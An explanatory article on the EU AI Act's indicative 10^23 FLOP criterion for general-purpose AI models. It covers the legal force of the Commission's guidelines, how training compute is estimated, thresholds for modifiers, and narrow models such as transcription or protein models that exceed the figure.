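# The EU AI Act's 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose AI models, and the narrow models it does not catch

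## What is the 10^23 FLOP criterion, and what legal force does it have?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use. Chapter V instead places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large trained models on which other firms build their products. A company has these duties only if its model is general-purpose, and the Act's definition of that term does not include a number.

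The European Commission, the EU's executive and the only body that enforces Chapter V, introduced the criterion in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. Under this indicative criterion, a model is likely to be general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The figure, a one followed by 23 zeros, is the total number of operations over the whole of training, not operations per second.

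### Models, systems and the duties at stake

An AI model is the trained part of an AI product. It consists of a mathematical structure and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An AI system is the product built around the model. The legislators made this distinction in recital 97, one of the numbered explanatory statements before the Act's articles. They wrote that a model needs further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become a system. A chatbot is a system, and the language model that writes its replies may also be part of a translation app and a tool for drafting contracts.

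Chapter V puts the duty to inform on the provider because a firm that builds on someone else's model cannot see how the supplier trained it. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, the provider must keep technical documentation, give downstream firms the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

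### The definition in Article 3(63)

The definition depends mainly on whether a model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The EU AI Office, the Commission department that supervises model providers, treats this generality test as decisive in its April 2025 working document, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The wording is demanding. A model that attempts many tasks but does them badly is not competent at them. A model that transcribes speech in every European language takes a wide range of inputs but arguably performs only one task. The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range.

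The definition also mentions models trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, the model learns by predicting parts of raw data, such as the next word in a text, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The words "including where" introduce this phrase, so self-supervision is an example, not a requirement. Recital 97 also lists unsupervised and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot take a model out of the category by training it some other way.

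A model can qualify "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", whether customers download it or use it through an API. It must also be a model that "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". Because the condition is about what can be done with the model, selling it inside a single app does not prove that it falls outside the definition.

The last exception covers models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to recital 97, the usual duties apply once a developer places the model on the market.

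Two more recitals help with the generality test. Recital 98 ties generality to having at least a billion parameters and a large, unspecified amount of training data. Recital 99 calls large generative models "a typical example" of general-purpose models, because they can flexibly generate text, audio, images or video and so serve many different tasks. Since "typical" allows for exceptions, a large generative model may still be narrow, and a model of some other kind may be general-purpose.

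### Paragraph 17 and the reasons for it

The Commission based the compute condition of its criterion on recital 98 and the output condition on recital 99. Under paragraph 17 of the guidelines, a model must meet both. Its training compute must be "greater than 10^23 FLOP", and it must be able to generate language ("whether in the form of text or audio"), images from text, or video from text. In footnotes, the Commission added that text includes computer code and audio includes speech. This list is narrower than the one in recital 99 because audio counts only where it carries language, and images and video count only where the model generates them from text.

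The European Commission said it set the criterion because Article 3(63) has no specific criteria against which companies can check their models, and many companies have to make that check themselves. It judged a list of capabilities unfeasible because general-purpose models differ so much in what they can do and how people use them. The AI Office had called benchmarks, which are standard tests of capability, "still too immature" in April, and in July the Commission said only that it might take them into account in future.

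The remaining option was compute, which developers can estimate without much trouble. It combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one number, so a single threshold covers both. The Commission conceded that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Compute measures how much calculation went into training, and a developer can use as much of it to train a model for one task as for a thousand. The condition about output partly makes up for this, since it excludes a chess engine or a weather model however much compute was used to train it.

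The criterion includes models that generate language because they can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and in the Commission's view no other kind of output confers such a wide range of capabilities. This seems right for current language models. The case for including image and video models is weaker. The Commission granted that such models typically have fewer capabilities and uses, but included text-to-image and text-to-video models because they can produce a wide range of visual outputs. This reasoning treats producing different pictures as performing different tasks. A provider could well object that drawing a cat and drawing a bridge are the same task, and the Commission offered no test results to settle the point in the paragraph making this argument.

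### The override in paragraph 20

Under paragraph 20, the generality test overrides the criterion in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks generality or competence across a wide range of tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model can also exceptionally pass the generality test without meeting the criterion, which makes it general-purpose.

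Paragraph 20 is drafted a little carelessly. Both of its sentences begin with "a general-purpose AI model", so the first, read literally, describes a general-purpose model that is not one. The intended meaning requires just "a model". Read that way, a model's classification depends on the generality test, whether or not the model meets the criterion. The criterion creates an expectation about the classification, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission thinks this expectation will seldom be wrong. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission states more bluntly that the criterion is "not an absolute rule".

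### From 10^22 to 10^23

The AI Office first proposed a lower, nominally stricter threshold in its consultation paper. Companies, researchers and civil society could comment on the paper from 22 April to 22 May 2025.

| | Consultation paper, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
| Output | Text and/or images | Language as text or audio, text-to-image, text-to-video |
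| If a model meets both conditions | Presumed general-purpose, unless there is evidence to the contrary | Indicated to be general-purpose, subject to the generality test |
| If its compute is too low | Presumed not general-purpose, unless there is evidence to the contrary | Indicated not to be general-purpose, subject to the generality test |

The new list of outputs counts speech as language, so the presumption can now cover a model trained only on speech. In April such a model fell outside the presumption, and the AI Office would have needed evidence, such as benchmark results, to classify it as general-purpose. The AI Office had also used a code-only model as an example of one whose provider might rebut the presumption. In July the Commission dropped that example and defined "text" to include code.

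Under a rebuttable presumption, once the basic fact is established, the conclusion stands until someone disproves it. An indicative criterion has no such rule. One plausible reason for the switch is that the guidelines don't bind providers, so they are a poor instrument for creating a presumption. The Act itself contains one, for the separate systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In practice the two approaches may not differ much, since under either one a provider whose model exceeds 10^23 FLOP will want to have evidence on file that the model is narrow.

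Footnote 4 of the guidelines explains the tenfold rise. Both figures are based on the compute that developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters. The AI Office put that at roughly 10^22 FLOP in April, and the Commission put it at roughly 10^23 in July because it had changed the sample of models. Several models in the earlier sample had taken less than 10^23 FLOP to train. The Commission deemed them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover, because academic groups, research non-profits and other non-commercial actors had trained them purely for research.

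This reason concerns whom the regulator wants to reach. It does not show that models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP lack generality, and the definition in Article 3(63) does not distinguish between commercial and non-commercial developers. A model in that range can still qualify as a general-purpose AI model under paragraph 20, although its provider gained a more favourable starting point in July. The AI Office's April example of a model in scope, trained on broad web text with 10^23 FLOP, now just misses the criterion, which requires more than 10^23 FLOP.

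The Commission approved the content of draft guidelines in July, and a further formal step probably followed. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), an entry by Marta Fasan of the University of Trento, dates the guidelines' enactment to November 2025 and describes the same figure, outputs and exceptions in both directions. The Commission's page for the guidelines gives only the July date and offers versions in all 24 official EU languages. Translation would explain the four-month gap.

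### Legal force

The Commission set the 10^23 figure in guidelines that Article 96(1) obliges it to issue on putting the Act into practice. The figure does not appear in the Act itself. The Commission acknowledged in the guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that disagrees with the figure can therefore base its argument directly on Article 3(63).

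The Commission will nevertheless base its enforcement on its own reading, and no national authority shares the power to enforce Chapter V. The number matters in practice mainly for this reason. Providers have to notify the Commission only at the much higher systemic-risk threshold, so at 10^23 FLOP a provider classifies its own model. If the AI Office has doubts, it can request information, evaluate the model and require measures up to a recall from the market. The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, up to 3% of that turnover.

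A provider that treats its model as narrow should expect to have to show why if the model exceeds 10^23 FLOP. A provider whose model is below that threshold has no safe harbour, though it can reasonably expect less attention. In either case, the Commission wrote that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary".

### Dates, first enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to investigate and fine providers only since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain an old model where that is impossible, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

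Before its powers began, the AI Office said through the European Commission's help desk for the Act that technical dialogues with providers were its "first tool of choice". Formal requests followed within weeks. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly received requests at the end of August, with questions about how each company tests its models for cybersecurity risks and responds to incidents. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* counts more than 30 recipients and describes these as the Office's first requests for information. The security questions relate to the extra duties for the most advanced models, which are trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP.

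The EU also amended the Act that summer. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force three days later. It did not change the definition of a general-purpose AI model, the provisions on model providers' duties and fines, or the 2025 and 2027 dates. The only changes to Article 3 in the text from the Council of the EU (2026) are a reworded definition of "safety component" and two new definitions for smaller companies. The Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

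In the Council's text, the new enforcement powers in Articles 75a to 75d apply to certain AI systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A company that supplies only a model remains under the older powers. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial online guide, instead describes these articles as powers over general-purpose model providers.

The Commission could change the figure without any amendment to the Act. It has committed to reviewing the guidelines when experience with them, court rulings, or changes in technology and the market make it necessary, and it may then amend or withdraw them. In the consultation paper, the AI Office had already singled out the compute threshold as "likely to change in the future".

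## How is training compute counted, and which models exceed 10^23 FLOP?

A provider classifies its own model, so it first has to estimate how much compute it used for training. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission describes two ways to do this. The provider can estimate compute from the model's architecture and the amount of training data, or from the chips it used and how long they ran. It may also use another method if the result is accurate enough.

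### Estimating from the architecture

Almost all general-purpose models today are neural networks, and developers train them by repeating two steps. In the forward pass, the network computes an output from a piece of training data. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of these full passes multiplied by the operations in each one. For many large language models, this simplifies to:

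C ≈ 6 × P × D

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- P is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers split text. Text that a developer uses twice counts twice.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four.

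The formula suits dense transformers, the common type of language model that uses every parameter for every token. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. The EU AI Office noted in April 2025 that the relevant number for these models is the number of parameters active in each forward pass, but the Commission's annex has no worked example of such a model.

The annex has eight worked examples, labelled A to H. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

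6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Model C has only 600 million parameters, but its developer used 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Model C exceeds 10^23 FLOP and Model A does not, even though Model A is six times as large, because Model C's developer trained it on eleven times as much data.

This fits poorly with recital 98, under which models with "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data should count as general. Model A has almost four billion parameters, and its 3.3 trillion training tokens are a lot of text by any ordinary standard, so it looks like a general-purpose model under the recital even though it doesn't meet the criterion. Model C is too small for the recital but meets the compute condition.

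The Commission has some discretion because the legislators did not specify how much data counts as "large" and treated the number of parameters as one of several signs of generality. In effect, the Commission took "large" to mean the amount of data developers now use to train models with about a billion parameters. A model with one billion parameters reaches the 10^23 FLOP threshold at about 17 trillion training tokens, one with 7 billion parameters at 2.4 trillion tokens, and one with 70 billion parameters at about 240 billion tokens. Model A's provider would be unwise to rely on the compute figure alone, since the generality test can override it.

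### Estimating from the hardware

The other formula needs no information about the model's design:

C = N × L × H × U

- N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak theoretical speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieved.

Model B generates images and has about one billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 GPU hours on A100 chips, a figure that already combines N and L. The Commission assumed a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%:

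200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounded this to 10^23. Without the rounding, Model B is 8% above the threshold, but at 45% utilisation it would be 3% below, so the classification of a model this close depends on the utilisation rate that the Commission had to assume.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

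| Model | Parameters | Training | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 A100 hours | About 10^23 |
| C (language) | 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D (language) | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
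| F (language) | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G (language) | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens (61 billion, repeated 164 times) | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H (language) | 1 billion | 370,000 H100 hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The Commission used these eight models to justify the threshold. Their training compute varies by a factor of almost nine, and the median is a little above 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold of 10^23 is a round number near the bottom of the sample.

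### What counts as training compute

The Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For the 10^23 line, it is only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, it is the cumulative total, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. (Readers who look this up should go to paragraph 118. The cross-references elsewhere in the guidelines lead to paragraph 115, which is about enforcement dates.)

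When a developer has one model write synthetic training text for another, the compute for training on the text counts towards 10^23, but on the natural reading the compute for writing it does not, because writing it changes nothing in the new model. For the cumulative total, the developer must also count the compute for writing the text, unless the text is publicly accessible. This includes text it discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

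The rules are less clear for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the developer updates its parameters according to how good the attempts were. Compute used for the updates counts towards the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but the Commission did not specify whether generating the attempts contributes "directly" to the updates, and therefore whether that compute counts too. A provider near the threshold should record which interpretation it chose.

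Even the cumulative total leaves some things out. The Commission's examples are the compute for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what the developers learn from them
- training the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one
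- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training
- recalculating intermediate results to save memory

The exclusion for distillation probably matters most for small models. A distilled model can acquire some of its parent's abilities with far less compute, and the parent's training compute isn't counted. The distilled model could therefore stay below 10^23 FLOP and still be more capable than a model above that threshold.

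### The 30% error margin

A provider's estimate of training compute must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the estimate is 0.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 0.56 × 10^23 to 1.04 × 10^23, so it may be above the threshold. The Commission did not explain how to classify such a model. The margin is a standard of accuracy, so a provider with an estimate of 1.2 × 10^23 cannot subtract 30% and declare its model below the threshold.

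By the same arithmetic, a model with an estimate between about 0.77 × 10^23 and 1.43 × 10^23 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold. Models B and C are in this range, and Model A is just outside it. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties in any case. For a model in this range, evidence about what it can do is likely to matter more than a more precise compute estimate.

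*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended requiring that compute be estimated both ways, because a large gap between the two estimates can reveal a mistake or a false report. The Commission left the choice of method to providers.

### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune another firm's model, training it further on their own data, instead of training one from scratch. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

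Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23. A company that fine-tunes the whole model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is one five-thousandth of the threshold. It would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Because the number of parameters cancels out, a modifier that trains the whole model exceeds the threshold only if it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that it would treat modifiers of small and large models equally.

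If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes 10^23 FLOP, and the threshold becomes about 3.3 × 10^22. If the original model has systemic risk, the substitute is 10^25 and the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example above, not knowing the original figure would make the threshold seven times stricter, so it is worth looking for published parameter and token counts.

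A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for such models and must notify the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that companies making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

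Compute is a rough measure of how much a modification changes a model. Erben and colleagues noted that techniques applied after the main training run can greatly improve specific capabilities with fairly little compute, and the one-third rule would miss such a modification. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, discusses the more direct approach of comparing the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models.

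### How many models are above the line

The main public record comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training and calls models above 10^23 FLOP "large-scale". In July 2025 The Stack, citing Epoch AI, reported at least 201 such models and another 126 that may exceed the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) counts at least 324 models that are likely above it. The Stack's two figures add up to 327, which is close to that count.

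The May 2025 figure appears to be the latest total that Epoch AI itself has stated, and it is certainly out of date. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) shows earlier growth from two models in 2017 to 32 in 2022 and 127 in October 2024, when another 94 were likely above the line. The total of confirmed and likely models rose from 221 in October 2024 to 327 in July 2025, or about 12 a month. At that pace it would pass 500 by the end of 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but Epoch AI's database of models of all sizes did keep growing, from just over 3,000 in October 2025 to over 3,600 by October 2026.

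These counts probably miss many small models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of documentation for the database, less prominent models can take months to appear, and when a developer releases a family of models, Epoch AI gives preference to the one that took the most compute. The Commission's examples suggest that this could leave out many models that exceed 10^23 FLOP. The Commission did not name its models, but the figures for Models C and E, which are both above that threshold, match Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, the two smallest members of an open-weight family that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025.

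The counts are also inexact because Epoch AI often has to estimate compute from partial information. It considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. A model with a confident estimate of 2 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore be below the threshold.

Training at this scale is no longer limited to the largest companies. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* gives the cost of a model at the threshold as hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. In 2024, Epoch AI found that almost half of the large-scale models in its data had downloadable weights, and most of those were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, by September 2025 US developers had produced over half of the known large-scale models, Chinese developers had produced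 a quarter, and developers in the EU had produced 45 models.

Epoch AI's count is based on compute alone, so it is not a count of general-purpose models under the Act. Most of the models generate language, but some are narrow, and some may never have reached the EU market.

### Is compute a good proxy for generality?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an early defence of compute, Heim and Koessler (2024) considered it the most suitable metric at the time for identifying general-purpose models that deserve regulatory oversight. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. These are good reasons for using compute to find powerful models, but weaker reasons for using it to judge whether a model is general-purpose.

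Heim also co-wrote the later study, which is more cautious. Erben and colleagues still call compute the best available proxy for a model's potential capabilities before release, but they found that the link has weakened. More compute reliably makes a language model better at predicting the next token, but compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. The link has weakened partly because developers now gain more from later stages of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on those stages.

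The study recommends using compute thresholds only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This advice was about the systemic-risk threshold, but it also fits poorly with a criterion set so far below the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, which the US company xAI released in February 2025, took over 10^26 FLOP to train, more than a thousand times the Commission's figure. Training methods also keep improving, so each year developers can train more capable models at or just below 10^23 FLOP. To keep catching models of the same ability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold over time.

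*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to the April consultation that appears in the German parliament's lobby register, also warns that a compute threshold could catch too many models while missing large gains made with little compute. It proposes letting companies rely on capability tests instead. It still accepts compute as the best measure available for now, because the volume of data reveals little about its quality and spending is an even more indirect measure. It also says that isolating the compute used to generate the synthetic data that ends up in training is technically infeasible. The Commission kept the requirement to count this compute, but only for the cumulative total.

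The Act began with a technologically neutral definition of AI systems that depends on context. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart significantly from that approach.

The obvious alternative is to measure generality itself. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, worked out a way to do this for the Joint Research Centre. They started with 14 cognitive abilities and reduced them to four domains:

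- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

An evaluator would test a model in each domain, compare it with human performance and combine the four scores into one.

The result depends heavily on how the evaluator combines the domain scores. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth. Its ordinary average is 0.7, which looks fairly general, but its harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, is only 0.3. Burden and colleagues did not prescribe a method or a pass mark, and they think regulators would have to revisit both choices. Their proposal is closer to the Act's definition than a compute figure is, but companies could not have used it in July 2025 to determine whether their models were general-purpose.

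The European Commission defended compute as "the most suitable approach at present", despite its imperfections. In April, the EU AI Office had called it the best metric "for legal certainty". This holds up well as a claim about predictability, since a small company can calculate 6 × P × D in a minute, whereas capability tests take expertise and money.

The price of this convenience is probably highest below the line, where a provider whose model is general has little reason to come forward.

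## Which models above 10^23 FLOP are not general-purpose, and why?

Some models take far more than 10^23 FLOP to train and still do only one thing. The European Commission gave nine examples of models outside the definition, and eight of them were trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The ninth is a text model trained with 10^22 FLOP that also lacks a wide range of abilities. Two of the eight produce a kind of output that the criterion does not cover. The Commission considers that the other six meet the criterion but can do too few things to be general-purpose.

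| Developer trained the model specifically for | Meets the criterion, according to the Commission? | What keeps it outside |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess or video games | No | Output not on the list, few tasks |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | No | Output not on the list, few tasks |
| Transcribing speech | Yes, it generates text | Few tasks |
| Generating speech from text | Yes, it generates speech | Few tasks |
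| Increasing the resolution of images | Yes, it generates images | Few tasks |
| Filling in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes, it generates images | Few tasks |
| Generating music from prompts with lyrics | Yes, sung lyrics count as speech | Few tasks |
| Generating sound effects | Yes, it generates some speech | Few tasks |

### Transcription, step by step

A transcription model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP meets both conditions of the criterion, because its text output counts as language. The criterion therefore indicates that the model is general-purpose, but the generality test depends on what else it can do competently. A pure transcription model can write down a recorded question, but it cannot answer the question, summarise the recording or draft a reply. It is therefore outside the definition, and its provider has no duties under Chapter V.

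This result depends on a condition that the Commission repeated in all eight examples, that the model "can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks". The transcription example doesn't cover a model trained specifically for transcription if that model also answers questions well. The examples are therefore little help to providers, because they assume the model is narrow, which is the hard part to determine.

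The sound-effects model is the most informative of the eight because the Commission used it to explain what it means by competence. The model can produce speech, but its speech does not stay consistent "over the course of a brief conversation", so the Commission does not treat it as a competent use of language. A sound-effects model that could hold a sensible conversation would presumably lose the exemption, whatever its developer had trained it for.

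### Do the examples fit the rule?

The upscaling and inpainting models should fail the output condition, as the chess model does, unless they also accept text prompts. Paragraph 17 covers models that generate images from text, but an upscaling model starts from another image, and an inpainting model, which fills in gaps, starts from a damaged one. The Commission nevertheless wrote that each "can generate images" and so meets the criterion.

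The April consultation probably explains the upscaling example. The EU AI Office proposed then to count any model that could generate text or images as general-purpose, and one of its examples was an upscaler that could not generate images from a text description. The Commission narrowed the rule in July but kept the older reasoning. It also applied that reasoning to inpainting, which was not among the April examples, so it did more than leave one old sentence in place.

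Both models are outside the definition on either reading, but the mismatch matters more for a model that turns photographs into video without any text prompt. Under paragraph 17, the criterion indicates that such a model is not general-purpose. If generating any image or video is enough to meet the criterion, it indicates that the model is general-purpose, and the provider has to explain why the model is narrow. The narrower reading seems better because paragraph 17 states the rule and the examples only illustrate it.

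A consistent way of counting tasks is also hard to find. The Commission considers generating speech from text a narrow task, although such a model can read out a poem, a contract or a weather report. It considers text-to-image models potentially general because they can produce many different pictures. One possible defence is that a speech generator takes its content from the input, whereas an image model has to invent most of the picture. That distinction also fits transcription and upscaling, but it doesn't fit music, because a music model invents melodies, arrangements and voices from a short prompt. Recital 99 also mentions audio alongside images, but the Commission still called music generation narrow and gave no reason.

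A music model that produces only instrumental pieces is an easier case because it generates no language and therefore fails the output condition. Its provider does not need to argue about how many tasks composing involves.

### The missing code example

In April, the AI Office gave the example of a code-only model, which it thought could competently perform only "a narrow set of tasks (coding)". The July list does not include this example.

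The omission suggests that the Commission had become less willing to call coding narrow. That would be understandable, since a good code model can write programs, find bugs, explain what a function does and translate between programming languages, and much of its training data contains comments in ordinary English. But the Commission did not say that code models are general-purpose, and it may have dropped the example for another reason. The July footnote that counts code as text is even weaker evidence of a change, because the AI Office had already treated code as text when it applied the presumption in April. A provider can still argue under paragraph 20 that its code model is narrow, but it can no longer point to an official example.

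### Narrow ability and narrow use

If a bank licenses a large language model and instructs it to answer only questions about accounts and cards, the chatbot is a narrow product, but the model is still general-purpose because it could write a poem or debug a program if the bank changed the instructions.

The model's supplier normally has the Chapter V duties, and the bank is responsible for the chatbot as an AI system. The Commission's guidelines change this division in a few situations:

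- If the bank developed the model itself, launching the chatbot in the EU places the model on the market, and the bank has both sets of duties.
- The same applies if customers never interact with the model but the bank uses it for internal work that is essential to its services or affects people's rights.
- If the bank obtained the model outside the EU from a supplier that had clearly excluded its use in the EU, the bank becomes the model's provider when it launches the chatbot there.

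Lawyers' summaries do not always distinguish between what a model can do and what it is used for. The law firm Freshfields describes the excluded models as "limited to narrow tasks", which is about ability. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that a model is excluded if it "only performs a narrow range of tasks", which the bank could read as a description of its chatbot.

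Fine-tuning is less clear-cut than instructions. A company might train its own general language model on translations until it did little else, and sell only that version. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, which suggests that the company cannot simply call the result a new, narrow model. But the company never sold the general version, and the definition depends on what a model can do. The guidelines do not resolve this. A cautious provider would test whether the old abilities are gone, since fine-tuning can leave them largely intact.

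### What a provider can show

The Commission did not specify a benchmark, minimum number of tasks or procedure for showing that a model is narrow. A formal procedure does exist for disputing systemic-risk status, in which the provider submits its arguments with its notification and bears the burden of proof. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its views and give it access to the file. The heavier duties continue in the meantime. Even after the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

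The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists submissions such as systemic-risk notifications and requests for reassessment, but none for claiming that a model is not general-purpose. A provider of a narrow model therefore has less paperwork, but no official decision to rely on. If the AI Office later decides that the model is general-purpose, the provider may already have been in breach for months.

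A provider could reasonably base its own file on the evidence the Commission requests in systemic-risk disputes, which includes the model's architecture, training data and methods, inputs and outputs, expected use of tools, and benchmark results. The most persuasive evidence would probably be a record of serious attempts to make the model do tasks outside its intended purpose, because failures on a few badly chosen prompts would not show much.

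Burden and colleagues, whose proposal for measuring generality predates any official test, say that evaluators have to use tests that suit the model's inputs and outputs, since a text model's failure to interpret raw audio is not evidence about its reasoning. They also say that a model that handles several kinds of input or output counts as competent in a cognitive domain if it is competent there in just one of them, so a provider can't offset strong text results by averaging them with poor audio results.

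They also point out that tools such as search engines and calculators can greatly extend what a model can do, and leave policymakers to decide which tools an evaluator should allow. The Commission has not decided this for the generality test.

### Four kinds of real model

The Commission's examples are hypothetical, and actual models for some of these tasks need much less compute. The Commission named no real models, so the classifications below are inferences from its guidelines.

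**Games.** Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The program outputs moves and estimates of who is winning, so it does not meet the output condition, and playing Go is a narrow ability.

**DNA and proteins.** The Arc Institute, a US research organisation, trained the larger version of its DNA model Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula 6 × P × D gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for its largest ESM3 protein model. Both models are probably outside the criterion, although researchers often call them biological language models, because the strings of letters they produce are not language in the sense the Commission had in mind, a means to communicate and reason.

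Models with systemic risk are a subclass of general-purpose models, so Chapter V does not require a provider to assess biological risks from a model that only designs DNA or proteins, even if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Google DeepMind trained its weather-forecasting model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. Even if every chip had run at its peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP per second throughout, the total would be about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold. GraphCast also doesn't generate language or create images from text.

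**Speech recognition.** OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3, which has 1.55 billion parameters, on two passes through five million hours of audio. The model splits each second into 50 positions, so it processed about 1.8 trillion positions in training. Counting every parameter at every position gives about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, again below the threshold. Whisper can also identify the language and translate speech into English, but it performs only a few tasks.

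So at this scale, the exclusion matters most for the biological models. A transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP would use about 60 times the compute estimated here for Whisper.

### Hard cases

The guidelines contain no example of a translation model, a speech model built on a language model, or a robot-control model, so the reasoning here is again by analogy.

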